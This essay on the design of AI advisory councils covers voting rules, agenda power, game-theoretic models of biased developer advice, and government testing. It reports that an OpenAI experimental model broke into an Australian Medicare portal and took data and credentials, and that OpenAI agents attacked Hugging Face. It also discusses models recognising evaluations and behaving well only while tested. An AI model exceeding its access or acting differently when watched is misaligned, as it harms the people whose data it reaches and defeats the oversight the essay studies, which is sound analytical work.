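Many councils try to avoid voting. FSC's rules define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, which doesn't require everyone to agree, and a motion that meets the voting thresholds counts as having consensus. A council without such thresholds has to rely on its chair to judge when opposition is serious enough to stop a proposal.

A consensus rule can encourage members to look for an answer everyone can accept, but it can also give the most stubborn member an unrecorded veto. Suppose 12 members of an AI council want to require developers to submit models for outside testing and one objects. The chair might change "must" to "should consider", and the final report would appear to show unanimous support for a recommendation that hardly any member wanted.

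In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger described serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where he helped draft "red lines" for uses that Europe should never allow, such as governments scoring their citizens. He wrote that the chair, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry members then insisted on dropping "red lines" as well. The published guidelines referred to "critical concerns" instead and did not show who had objected to what. This account comes from one disappointed member, and the EU later banned such social scoring anyway.

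### Strategic voting under unanimity

In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the political scientists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer identified another possible problem with formal unanimity. In their model, each juror has a private piece of evidence that is usually but not always right. If one juror's evidence points to innocence, her vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. In that case, the others probably have evidence of guilt, and together it may outweigh hers. She may therefore vote to convict despite her own evidence.

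When every juror reasons this way, their votes reveal less of what they know. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that as a jury grows, the risk of convicting an innocent person disappears under a majority or fixed supermajority rule, but not when the verdict must be unanimous.

The same reasoning can apply to a council that must be unanimous to raise an alarm. Suppose half of new AI models are dangerous, each of the council's 13 members independently judges a model correctly 80 percent of the time, and members consider a false alarm as bad as a missed danger. If everyone votes honestly, the council raises the alarm for only about 5 percent of dangerous models. If they vote strategically, members with reassuring evidence still vote for an alarm about 82 percent of the time, and the council catches 63 percent of dangerous models but raises the alarm for 14 percent of safe ones. A simple majority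 of honest members would be right about 99 percent of the time for both dangerous and safe models.

These figures overstate the problem for most councils because, in the model, members can't talk before they vote. Peter Coughlan showed in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) that jurors with similar aims can share their evidence honestly in a preliminary vote, after which unanimity works much better. An AI council with a three-hour meeting can hold a preliminary vote too.

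Discussion helps less when members want different things. If an alarm would delay a product that one member's employer sells, she may vote against the alarm whatever the evidence. If she does, a council that requires a unanimous vote cannot raise it. With a threshold of seven votes, the other 12 members in the example would still catch 98 percent of dangerous models.

A council could set an even lower threshold for requesting more tests, such as three worried members. This would catch almost every dangerous model, but it would also send about half of the safe ones for further testing. That may be acceptable if a test takes two days, but not if it delays a release by six months.

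### Publishing disagreement

A minority report lets members who lose an argument publish their reasons alongside the main findings. The physicist Richard Feynman got something similar when he served on the commission that investigated the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. He threatened to take his name off its report unless it included his own appendix. In the appendix, he wrote that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. Feynman's figures showed how large the disagreement was, whereas a shared text might only have called for better communication about risk.

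A right to publish dissent would reduce the pressure on an AI council's members to agree on something vague. A majority could recommend compulsory testing, and company members could explain why they thought the tests would cost too much. Ministers would then have to deal with the disagreement instead of a weak compromise.

Dissenting reports can also cause problems. A minister who dislikes the main recommendation can quote the minority and do nothing, and members who can always write their own report may put less effort into finding a compromise. Companies can also afford to write better dissents than small charities can. A council could limit these problems by setting a page limit, offering every dissenter help from its staff, and publishing both reports on the same day. It should also say how many members supported each report, so that readers don't overestimate support for the dissent.

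### Who controls the agenda

The order of votes can decide the result even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose a council has three equal blocs and must choose between compulsory tests, voluntary tests and no tests. The first bloc prefers them in that order. The second prefers voluntary tests, then no tests, then compulsory tests. The third prefers no tests because it would rather spend the money elsewhere, and it ranks voluntary tests last because they let companies claim to be safe after doing very little work. If the council votes between two of the options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the remaining one wins by two blocs to one, whichever option it is.

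Two blocs prefer compulsory tests to voluntary ones, two prefer voluntary tests to none, and two prefer none to compulsory ones. If the chair first puts compulsory tests against voluntary ones, compulsory tests win, then lose to no tests. If she starts with voluntary tests against none, voluntary tests win, then lose to compulsory ones. The option she saves for last always wins, so she can choose the outcome without voting.

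FSC's assembly considers changes to the organisation's statutes first, then policy motions in an order that members choose through a survey. The survey counts every member equally, whereas formal votes are weighted to balance the chambers. A chamber with many members could therefore move its preferred motions up the list, and motions that the assembly doesn't reach lapse.

Proposers get three minutes to introduce a motion, and then FSC's staff give their own assessment. Members had to submit motions by the end of January 2025 for an assembly that October. Each chamber could choose only one motion for late amendment, and the amendment needed the board's approval and signed support from ten members of every chamber. The proposal for an Indigenous chamber needed an exception so that its supporters could submit it during the assembly, and FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure*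 (2025) put that exception to the members. Hundreds of people would struggle to finish in a week without rules like these, but the rules favour members who can prepare months ahead.

Deciding what happens in private is another form of agenda power. GFAN (2025), a network of campaigners for the Global Fund, reported that discussions at the Fund's May 2025 board meeting were less transparent than usual, as members faced possible funding cuts.

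Government holds much of the agenda-setting power on AI councils. Canada's prime minister helps set the National Council's agenda, and officials ran the secretariat of Britain's former AI Council. Whoever writes the first draft of a report also has an advantage, because members with an hour to read it will probably correct sentences rather than ask for a missing chapter, such as one on incident reporting.

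Councils can share control over agendas and drafting fairly easily. A council could let any three members add an item to the agenda, and it could hire its own secretary instead of borrowing one from the ministry. When members disagree, the staff could draft both versions of a recommendation before the meeting. On a council that mostly discusses AI adoption, a member who represents safety concerns may gain more from a guaranteed agenda item than from an extra vote.

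### Vetoes over high-risk language models

In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving stakeholder groups much more power over language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Under their system of graduated participation, low-risk uses would need public comments and hearings, and medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, stakeholder groups would share in binding decisions, with vetoes and a right of appeal.

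A veto would give people the most say where they have the most to lose. It would also force a developer to negotiate with a group it could otherwise ignore.

A veto's effect depends on what happens when the groups don't all agree. Suppose seven groups must each approve a decision, and each does so independently 90 percent of the time. All seven will approve it only 48 percent of the time. If models need this approval before release, about half of proposed releases will be blocked. But if the vote is on restricting a model already on the market, about half of proposed restrictions will fail, and an industry group with a veto could keep a dangerous model available.

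Sahoo and Chhawacharia partly deal with this problem by defaulting to the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities when groups can't resolve a conflict. This would stop an industry veto from blocking protection, but it makes choosing those communities' representatives extremely important, and they admit they have no clear method for doing so. They also don't settle who the seven groups are, since the main proposal includes international partners but the appendix replaces them with regulators.

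The proposal also gives considerable agenda power to whoever measures the risk. It combines the groups' views into a severity score from 0 to 1. A safety committee could demand changes to a system that scores above 0.6 and temporarily suspend the use of one that scores above 0.8. A company with a system near either threshold would have good reason to dispute the formula, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their method for combining views may overlook strategic manipulation. They plan to test the score on past cases such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook data. Those cases mostly concern elections and surveillance and offer little guidance on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

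Giving groups a power to delay would be a safer start than giving them a permanent veto. Any recognised group could pause a high-risk government use of AI for 30 days while independent testers examined its objection. A minister could then overrule the group only by publishing her reasons, though she could act sooner if the pause itself put people in danger. A welfare group could have used such a power to stop a faulty benefits system before it sent out thousands of bills.

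## Why members who know the most may not say it all

A frontier developer on an AI council knows things that the other members don't. It has the results of its own safety tests, including any it hasn't published, and it may know about incidents in which its models misbehaved. It also has unreleased models, so it often knows months before everyone else what AI will be able to do. It may also be the only member that knows the actual cost of a safeguard it calls too expensive.

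Other members can rarely check what the best-informed members tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power now went towards improving alignment, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An outsider has no obvious way to find out what OpenAI counts as alignment work, or how much it did a year earlier.

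### The Medicare portal

Kwon had flown to Sydney to explain a breach. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't intend to release. The model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

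The dates below come mostly from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
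| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions in parliament | 109 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government, and did so by emailing an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later.

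Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected. Its staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He apologised and told the inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because a company determined to hide the breach could have sent no email at all, and Kwon agreed that the government might then never have discovered it.

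But even an honest report can mislead officials. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September also reported no evidence of this and called the breach "low impact". Ten days later OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By then its account included the retrieval of credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but the minister's staff had been working from an incomplete account.

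Officials were slow to share information too. Services Australia had not contacted the AI Safety Institute when one of the minister's staff asked about it on 19 September. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. An advisory council would have had less direct access to the facts than any of these officials.

OpenAI has also been slow to discuss other incidents. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it commented publicly on what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had reported it, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. In SBS News's *'Literally terrifying'*, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, said the public was relying on OpenAI's "goodwill" to find out what was happening.

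### How much a biased adviser can say

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much cheap talk can convey when an adviser knows the facts but wants something slightly different from what the decision-maker wants. The size of that difference is the adviser's bias.

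Suppose the right level of caution for a new AI model is equally likely to be any number from 0, for no safeguards, to 1, for a complete halt. The developer knows the right level, but the council that must choose a level doesn't. The council's loss is the square of its error, so an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, four times the loss from an error of 0.1. The developer always wants the level to be 0.1 lower than the right one, so its bias, b, is 0.1.

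If the council believed any number it heard, a developer who knew that the right level was 0.6 would say 0.5. A council that understood this would add 0.1 to every number. The developer would then say 0.4, the council would add 0.2, and the council would soon learn nothing from the numbers.

Vaguer advice can survive. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and the council responds to each word with the average of the levels it could stand for. For the words to be credible, the developer must have no reason to use the wrong one. At the cut-off between them, c, it must therefore like both responses equally, so its preferred level, c − b, has to lie halfway between the council's two answers:

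c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ + 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut-off between "low" and "high" is 0.7. The council sets caution at 0.35 if the developer says "low" and at 0.85 if it says "high". If the right level is 0.65, the developer wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so it says "low". If the right level is 0.75, it wants 0.65 and says "high". Both statements are true, but when the right level is 0.69, the council hears "low" and applies about half the caution it should.

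The council's average loss is about 0.031. Without advice, it would always choose 0.5 and lose about 0.083 on average, so even a biased developer is worth listening to. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the general formula for dividing the scale into more than two parts. Three messages become credible when the bias is below about 0.083. When the bias is 0.25 or more, the developer would say "low" whatever the facts, so the council learns nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected Crawford and Sobel's proof that advice takes this form, but the result still holds.

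The developer loses from this too. If the council could know that the developer was telling the truth, the developer would be 0.1 away from its preferred level every time, a loss of 0.01. When it can say only "low" or "high", its average loss is 0.041. A developer with a fairly small bias may therefore want a rule that makes its statements easier to believe. This is one possible reason OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

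Bias also depends on the subject, which matters on a council that advises on a general AI strategy. A developer and an industry minister both want businesses to use more AI, so the developer can give detailed, believable advice about what is holding businesses back. The same developer may have nothing credible to say about whether to delay its next model. A chair who has found it candid about adoption could easily trust it too much about the delay.

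### Letting the developer decide

If the developer knows the right answer and wants nearly the same thing as the council, the council might do better to let the developer decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating is better than taking advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision maker's uncertainty.

In the example, a developer that is free to decide chooses 0.1 too little caution every time, and the council loses only 0.01. The council loses three times as much when it takes advice and makes the decision itself.

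| Developer's bias | Credible messages | Loss if the council takes advice | Loss if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Delegating to the developer is better than ignoring it until its bias reaches about 0.289. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. These findings are a serious argument for self-regulation that doesn't assume companies are selfless.

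The council can sometimes do better still by giving the decision to an intermediary. With a bias of 0.25, the developer tells the council nothing useful, and letting the developer decide leaves the council with a loss of 0.063. Suppose the council instead gives the decision to someone with half the developer's bias, such as an official who used to work in the industry. The developer will tell her more because her aims are closer to its own, and the council's loss falls to about 0.052. Moderate sympathy for the industry can therefore be useful in the person who decides, though the council would have to judge the amount correctly.

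Many safety decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to release a model. Suppose a council would approve any model with a danger score below 0.5, while the developer would release anything below 0.7. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and harm rises in step with the score. Only the developer knows the scores, and it recommends every model below 0.7. These models have an average score of 0.35, so the council does best to approve them all, including those between 0.5 and 0.7, a fifth of all models, which it would have refused if it had known their scores. Although the council has formal authority, the developer effectively decides which models are released. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on decisions of this kind, finds that an uninformed decision maker gets the same result whether it takes advice or delegates the decision, and that a more biased adviser gets more bad projects approved.

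### Where AI doesn't fit the model

The case for delegation depends on the developer's bias being small. It probably is small on a question such as which of two similar filters works better, but it may be very large on whether to delay a product for a year, since the company bears most of the cost of the delay and the public gets most of the safety. The council also has to know the size and direction of the bias. A leading developer might want stricter rules than the public does if those rules would burden smaller rivals more. If the council doesn't know whether to adjust the developer's advice upwards or downwards, it may do best to accept the advice unadjusted, which gives the developer more room to mislead.

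Squared losses are a bigger problem because they penalize too much caution and too little equally. That makes sense for a model that drafts invoices, but not for one that could help someone start an epidemic.

Suppose too little caution does 100 times as much harm as the same amount of excess caution. Without advice, a council would always choose a caution level of about 0.91, for an average loss of about 0.28. Letting a developer with a bias of 0.1 decide would raise the average loss to 1.0, more than three times as much. With that bias, delegating becomes worse than ignoring the developer once too little caution is about 23 times as harmful as too much.

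Advice stops being informative even sooner, at about 16 times, because a nervous council reacts so strongly to any hint of danger that the developer gives the reassuring answer whatever the facts. This assumes that the developer's preferences stay the same while the council's change. A developer that feared a catastrophe as much as the public does would also want more caution, and its advice would be easier to believe.

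A developer may also leave out facts because it doesn't know them. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, iTnews cited people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face until well after others had contained it. A developer in that position could have answered a council's questions sincerely that July and still left out a major incident.

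Information can be expensive to gather. OpenAI said that its review of past incidents was searching about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser gets its information free. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) considers an adviser who has to pay for it, and finds that this adviser passes on everything it learns, since it would be wasteful to pay for details and then report them vaguely. But the adviser may choose to learn less in the first place. A council could therefore receive every test result a developer has and still miss a danger that the developer never tested for.

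The case for delegation is also weaker because a developer that makes the decision itself only needs to study what matters to its own interests. If it has to persuade a council instead, it has a reason to study what matters to both of them, because the council will discount anything that looks self-serving. Deimen and Szalay (2017) identify conditions in which this makes advice better than delegation.

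A council may not solve this problem by gathering its own evidence. Moreno de Barreda shows that an expert's advice can become vaguer when the decision maker has some independent information. In some cases the loss is larger than the gain, and both end up worse off. Her decision maker, however, sees only a rough, independent signal of the truth. Being able to check the developer's own claims would help a council much more.

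### Statements that a developer can prove

Listeners can verify some statements, so those statements aren't cheap talk. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Withholding information in such models is harder than it seems.

Suppose every developer runs the same safety test, which scores models from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous). A developer may legally withhold its score, but publishing a false one is a crime. A developer with a 1 publishes it to show that its model is safe. The council then knows that any silent developer has at least a 2, so a developer with a 2 also publishes, to avoid being mistaken for one with a higher score. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 4, until only developers with a 5 stay silent and the council can infer their score.

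Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this kind of reasoning in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). A sceptical decision maker who assumes the worst about anything missing can get all the facts from a single interested party, if she knows what the party wants and what information it has. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a less sophisticated decision maker can reach the right decision if the interested parties compete. For every wrong decision she might make, somebody must prefer the right one and be able to prove the case for it.

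When a council knows that a test exists, such as a standard test for biological dangers published by a national testing institute, it can ask each developer for its score and treat a refusal as a bad sign. It can't do the same for incidents it has never heard of. In late August 2026, OpenAI's silence about Medicare looked the same as that of a company with nothing to report. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that companies can keep bad news to themselves when outsiders aren't sure they have any news to disclose.

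Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. This was useful because members learned that the company had looked, but it would have been more useful if someone outside Anthropic had been able to check a sample of the transcripts.

### When a second adviser helps

Before his statement on AI in November, Britain's prime minister phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) gives a reason to think the second call may have added less than he hoped. The paper studies a decision maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. If both experts are biased in the same direction, she does no better than if she had consulted only the less biased one.

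Each developer has run private tests on its own models, so a council can uncover more facts by asking two developers than by asking one. A company may also be happy to point out a competitor's failures. But when all developers want the same answer to a question, such as whether the law should make them pay for outside tests, a council with five of them may learn little more than a council with one.

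Krishna and Morgan found that two experts who lean in opposite directions always tell the decision maker more than either would alone. If each can reply to the other, the decision maker may learn the whole truth. An AI council could apply this by hearing a developer and a safety researcher on the same evidence and then letting each respond. Hearing them on different days, with no right of reply, would lose much of the benefit.

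Wolitzky's slides describe a harsher method. The decision maker asks two informed advisers the same question, and if their answers differ, she does something that both of them hate. Each adviser then has good reason to tell the truth, as long as they expect the other to. Wolitzky notes that this isn't necessarily realistic. The method seems particularly unsuitable for AI, where honest researchers often disagree about what a test result means.

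Asking about several subjects at once can also help. Marco Battaglini showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) that two informed experts can reveal everything they know, even if they are very biased, when the decision has more than one dimension. The decision maker relies on each expert only for the part of the answer where their interests don't conflict. Suppose a developer wants weaker tests but doesn't mind whether the government publishes the results, and a security agency wants secrecy but doesn't mind how strict the tests are. The council should ask the agency how strict to make the tests and the developer which results are safe to publish. Real interests rarely divide so neatly, though. A developer with poor results, for example, would want secrecy too.

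Even a single adviser can sometimes give a credible ranking. Wolitzky's slides give the example of a shop with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The customer can't believe the shop when it says a product is good, but she can believe it when it says which of the two is better, because it makes money from either. The ranking raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the customer benefits too. A council could similarly ask a developer which of two models the government should test first. The answer would be credible as long as the developer didn't mind which was tested first.

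Someone also has to find the evidence. *Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why it can be better to have two people argue opposite sides than to ask one neutral person to investigate both. The paper assumes that investigators' rewards depend on the final decision, because outsiders can't easily measure their effort. A neutral investigator who has found a strong reason to restrict a model has little reason to look for evidence on the other side, because it might cancel out the first finding and leave everything as it was. Two advocates don't have this problem, because each gains by finding more evidence for their own side.

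A government could use this idea by paying a small team to make the best case against each major release, while the developer makes the case in favour. But advocates may hide evidence that hurts their side, and the developer could do so more easily because it controls the model and most of the records.

Nearly all of these methods need a second party who also knows the facts, and civil society often doesn't. The experts in Krishna and Morgan's model and in Battaglini's all know everything relevant. A charity on an AI council has usually read what the developer has published and perhaps talked to some former employees. In August 2026 it could have argued that Australia needed a law on incident reporting, but if OpenAI had told the council that its recent tests had gone well, the charity could not have mentioned Medicare.

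Adding civil society seats can therefore improve a council's judgement about what matters without adding much to its knowledge of what has happened. A charity is still a good source on harms its own members experience, as welfare groups were on Australia's Robodebt scheme. But to be an informed opponent on a developer's private tests, a council member would need access to the results or the model. Even access may not be enough if nobody looks in time. Services Australia had its own logs of activity on the portal but still learned of the breach from OpenAI.

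### Too much information

A company can also keep a council from learning what matters by giving it too much information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2011) argued that American administrative law has no rules to control the flow of information into government decisions or to ensure that the people involved can keep up with it. Court rulings meant to make agencies more open unintentionally rewarded companies for flooding the agencies with detail.

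In the longer version of her article, Wagner (2010) blamed Congress and the courts for not requiring anyone to filter what they submit to agencies. Agencies have to consider the material they receive, and a party that leaves out an argument may be unable to raise it later in court, so its lawyers include everything. Groups that can't afford to read it all drop out. Wagner calls the result information capture, and it can happen without anyone lying or hiding anything.

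Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied how interest groups took part when the US Environmental Protection Agency set standards for toxic air emissions. Companies and their associations had far more contact with the agency than public interest groups did, especially before it published its proposals. This doesn't by itself prove that companies got what they wanted, since the agency had to get technical details about their factories from someone.

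Advice from an AI council rarely ends up in court, so developers have less reason to put every argument on record, but they could still send members more than they can read. Suppose a developer sends the council a 300-page report on a new model a week before a meeting. At 30 pages an hour, a member needs ten hours to read it. If the one worrying test result is on page 212, most members will probably never see it.

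A council could ask the developer for a two-page statement of the worst results, signed by a senior executive, with the full report attached. The page limit would force the developer to say which results it considers most serious. If a problem in the full report later caused harm, anyone could check whether the statement had mentioned it.

### What people do in experiments

People may be more truthful than the cheap-talk model predicts. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang tested the model in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006). Students played a game for money in which one player saw a secret number and sent a message about it to the other, who then chose an action. Messages became less informative as the players' interests diverged, which fits the theory. But senders told the truth more often than the theory predicts, and receivers trusted them more. Messages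 still carried some information when the players' interests differed so much that the theory predicts they would carry none.

Some people dislike lying, and others may not consider how much a listener will discount what they say. Either tendency would help an AI council. An engineer who represents a developer may answer a direct question truthfully even if a vaguer answer would suit her employer, so members should put specific questions to the people who did the work.

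The experiments are only a rough guide to how companies behave, though. The students were playing for small sums, whereas a delayed release can cost a developer a great deal of money. The senders also acted alone, while a developer's written answer to a council normally goes through managers, lawyers and communications staff. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig found that people lied more about a result when they could first discuss it in a group of three than when they reported it alone. The discussions seemed to weaken members' belief that honesty was expected of them.

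## How a body can get information that companies do not control

A council that wants to check a developer's claims needs someone outside the company to examine its models, files or accidents. Some governments now test models themselves, and the EU has given a panel of outside experts a formal way to warn of risks. Aviation and nuclear power have older methods that AI councils could borrow.

### Government testing in Britain

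Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) often test advanced models before release and look for ways round their safeguards. Developers provide the models under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so they can refuse.

LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic withheld its latest model in September 2026. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. Later that month, reports said both companies could withhold new models. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

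The companies may not have had much choice, because the White House had reportedly asked both of them to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law could require companies to submit any model they sell in Britain, but it couldn't make an American company disobey the US government.

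AISI publishes only part of what it finds. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, covered more than 30 models but gave combined results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers said that every system AISI tested could still be tricked into ignoring its safeguards in some way, and that protection varied across companies. A council would need each company's results to know which company to question.

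On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulated company had no human defenders. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping attackers, so they did more than an ordinary customer could get them to do.

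People outside government can find it hard to learn more. In September a parliamentary committee studying AI and the workforce complained, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that AISI had taken almost two months to answer its request for a meeting and had then offered a date during a recess, when members were away. An advisory council with no legal powers could expect to wait at least as long.

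Ministers have much better access. AISI's government page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, and Burnham's AI Taskforce has been responsible for it since July. Jade Leung, who helped set up AISI and was its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser that autumn, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She can tell the people running the national AI strategy what the tests mean before they decide. But the Taskforce also promotes growth and adoption, so she may have to bring unwelcome results to colleagues who want to introduce a product quickly, for example in hospitals.

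AISI has no direct regulatory powers but appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Staff at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A testing body close to political leaders is more likely to be heard, but the leader it briefs may also be able to suppress a bad result. A law could reduce that risk by requiring testers to publish a summary of every test by a fixed date.

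### When a model recognises the test

A council learns less from tests if models behave better when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues had models rate how likely transcripts were to come from tests rather than real use. Given one of each, the best model would give the test the higher rating about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models may well be better at recognizing tests.

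Suppose 20 of every 100 new models would behave dangerously in real use. A test catches 18 of them and wrongly fails four of the 80 safe ones. Of the 78 models that pass, two are dangerous, or about 3 percent. Now suppose half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The test catches only nine, so 87 models pass and 11 of them are dangerous, or about 13 percent. A developer can truthfully publish a pass in both cases, but in the second case the pass is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

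Some people conclude that this weakens disclosure. A council can still treat a developer's refusal to publish a score as a bad sign, but it can no longer treat a good score as strong evidence of safety. However, the problem mostly affects reassuring results. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew the network was fake. That is partly why AISI called its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A model also has more trouble distorting records of its ordinary use, as long as it can't tell which of its actions people will check.

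### The letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November 2026 about AI systems that help build their successors. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) came out the next day. According to The Straits Times, they warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They thought AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it, but said they were highly uncertain.

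According to a summary of the letter by the business magazine Inc. Russia, companies increasingly use their most powerful models in their own laboratories for months before release, and may never release some of them. Officials and independent researchers may therefore find out late what AI can do. Outsiders also often can't check whether a company keeps to its own safety limits.

Much of the letter's evidence came from the companies. Anthropic said that in August its Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26 percent of its research tasks, up from less than 1 percent in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. AISI acknowledged that many of these figures rested on the developers' own assessments. AISI is one of the best-placed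 public bodies in the world for testing AI, but it had to rely on numbers it couldn't fully check for the trend that worried its directors most.

According to 10 Downing Street, AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to. The warning supported his call for an international agreement on AI, so he had little reason to hide it. A letter saying that his own adoption plans were unsafe might not have been published.

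AISI plans to draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, managing their risks and being open about automated research. In October the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed going further by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). A bill in Congress would make large developers publish a quarterly risk assessment of their internal use of AI, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Either rule would give a council information it could question before a model reached the public, although the companies would still supply that information themselves.

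### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Union's Scientific Panel has a formal way to start an investigation. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel for two-year terms. They advise on general-purpose models, including how to test them and which ones pose risks serious enough for the strictest rules. Their job is narrower and more technical than that of the Advisory Forum, which covers the whole AI Act.

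The Act requires the Commission to choose the experts for their current scientific or technical knowledge. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, take instructions from no one, and declare their interests publicly.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or meets the conditions for the strictest rules. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or restrict the model, and can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

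An alert obliges the Commission to do very little. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use these powers, and there is no equivalent of the British rule that required ministers to respond to the Climate Change Committee by a fixed date. The panel does not appear to have issued an alert in its first six months. This is little evidence of how safe the models are, because the Commission's enforcement powers only began in August and Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish an alert.

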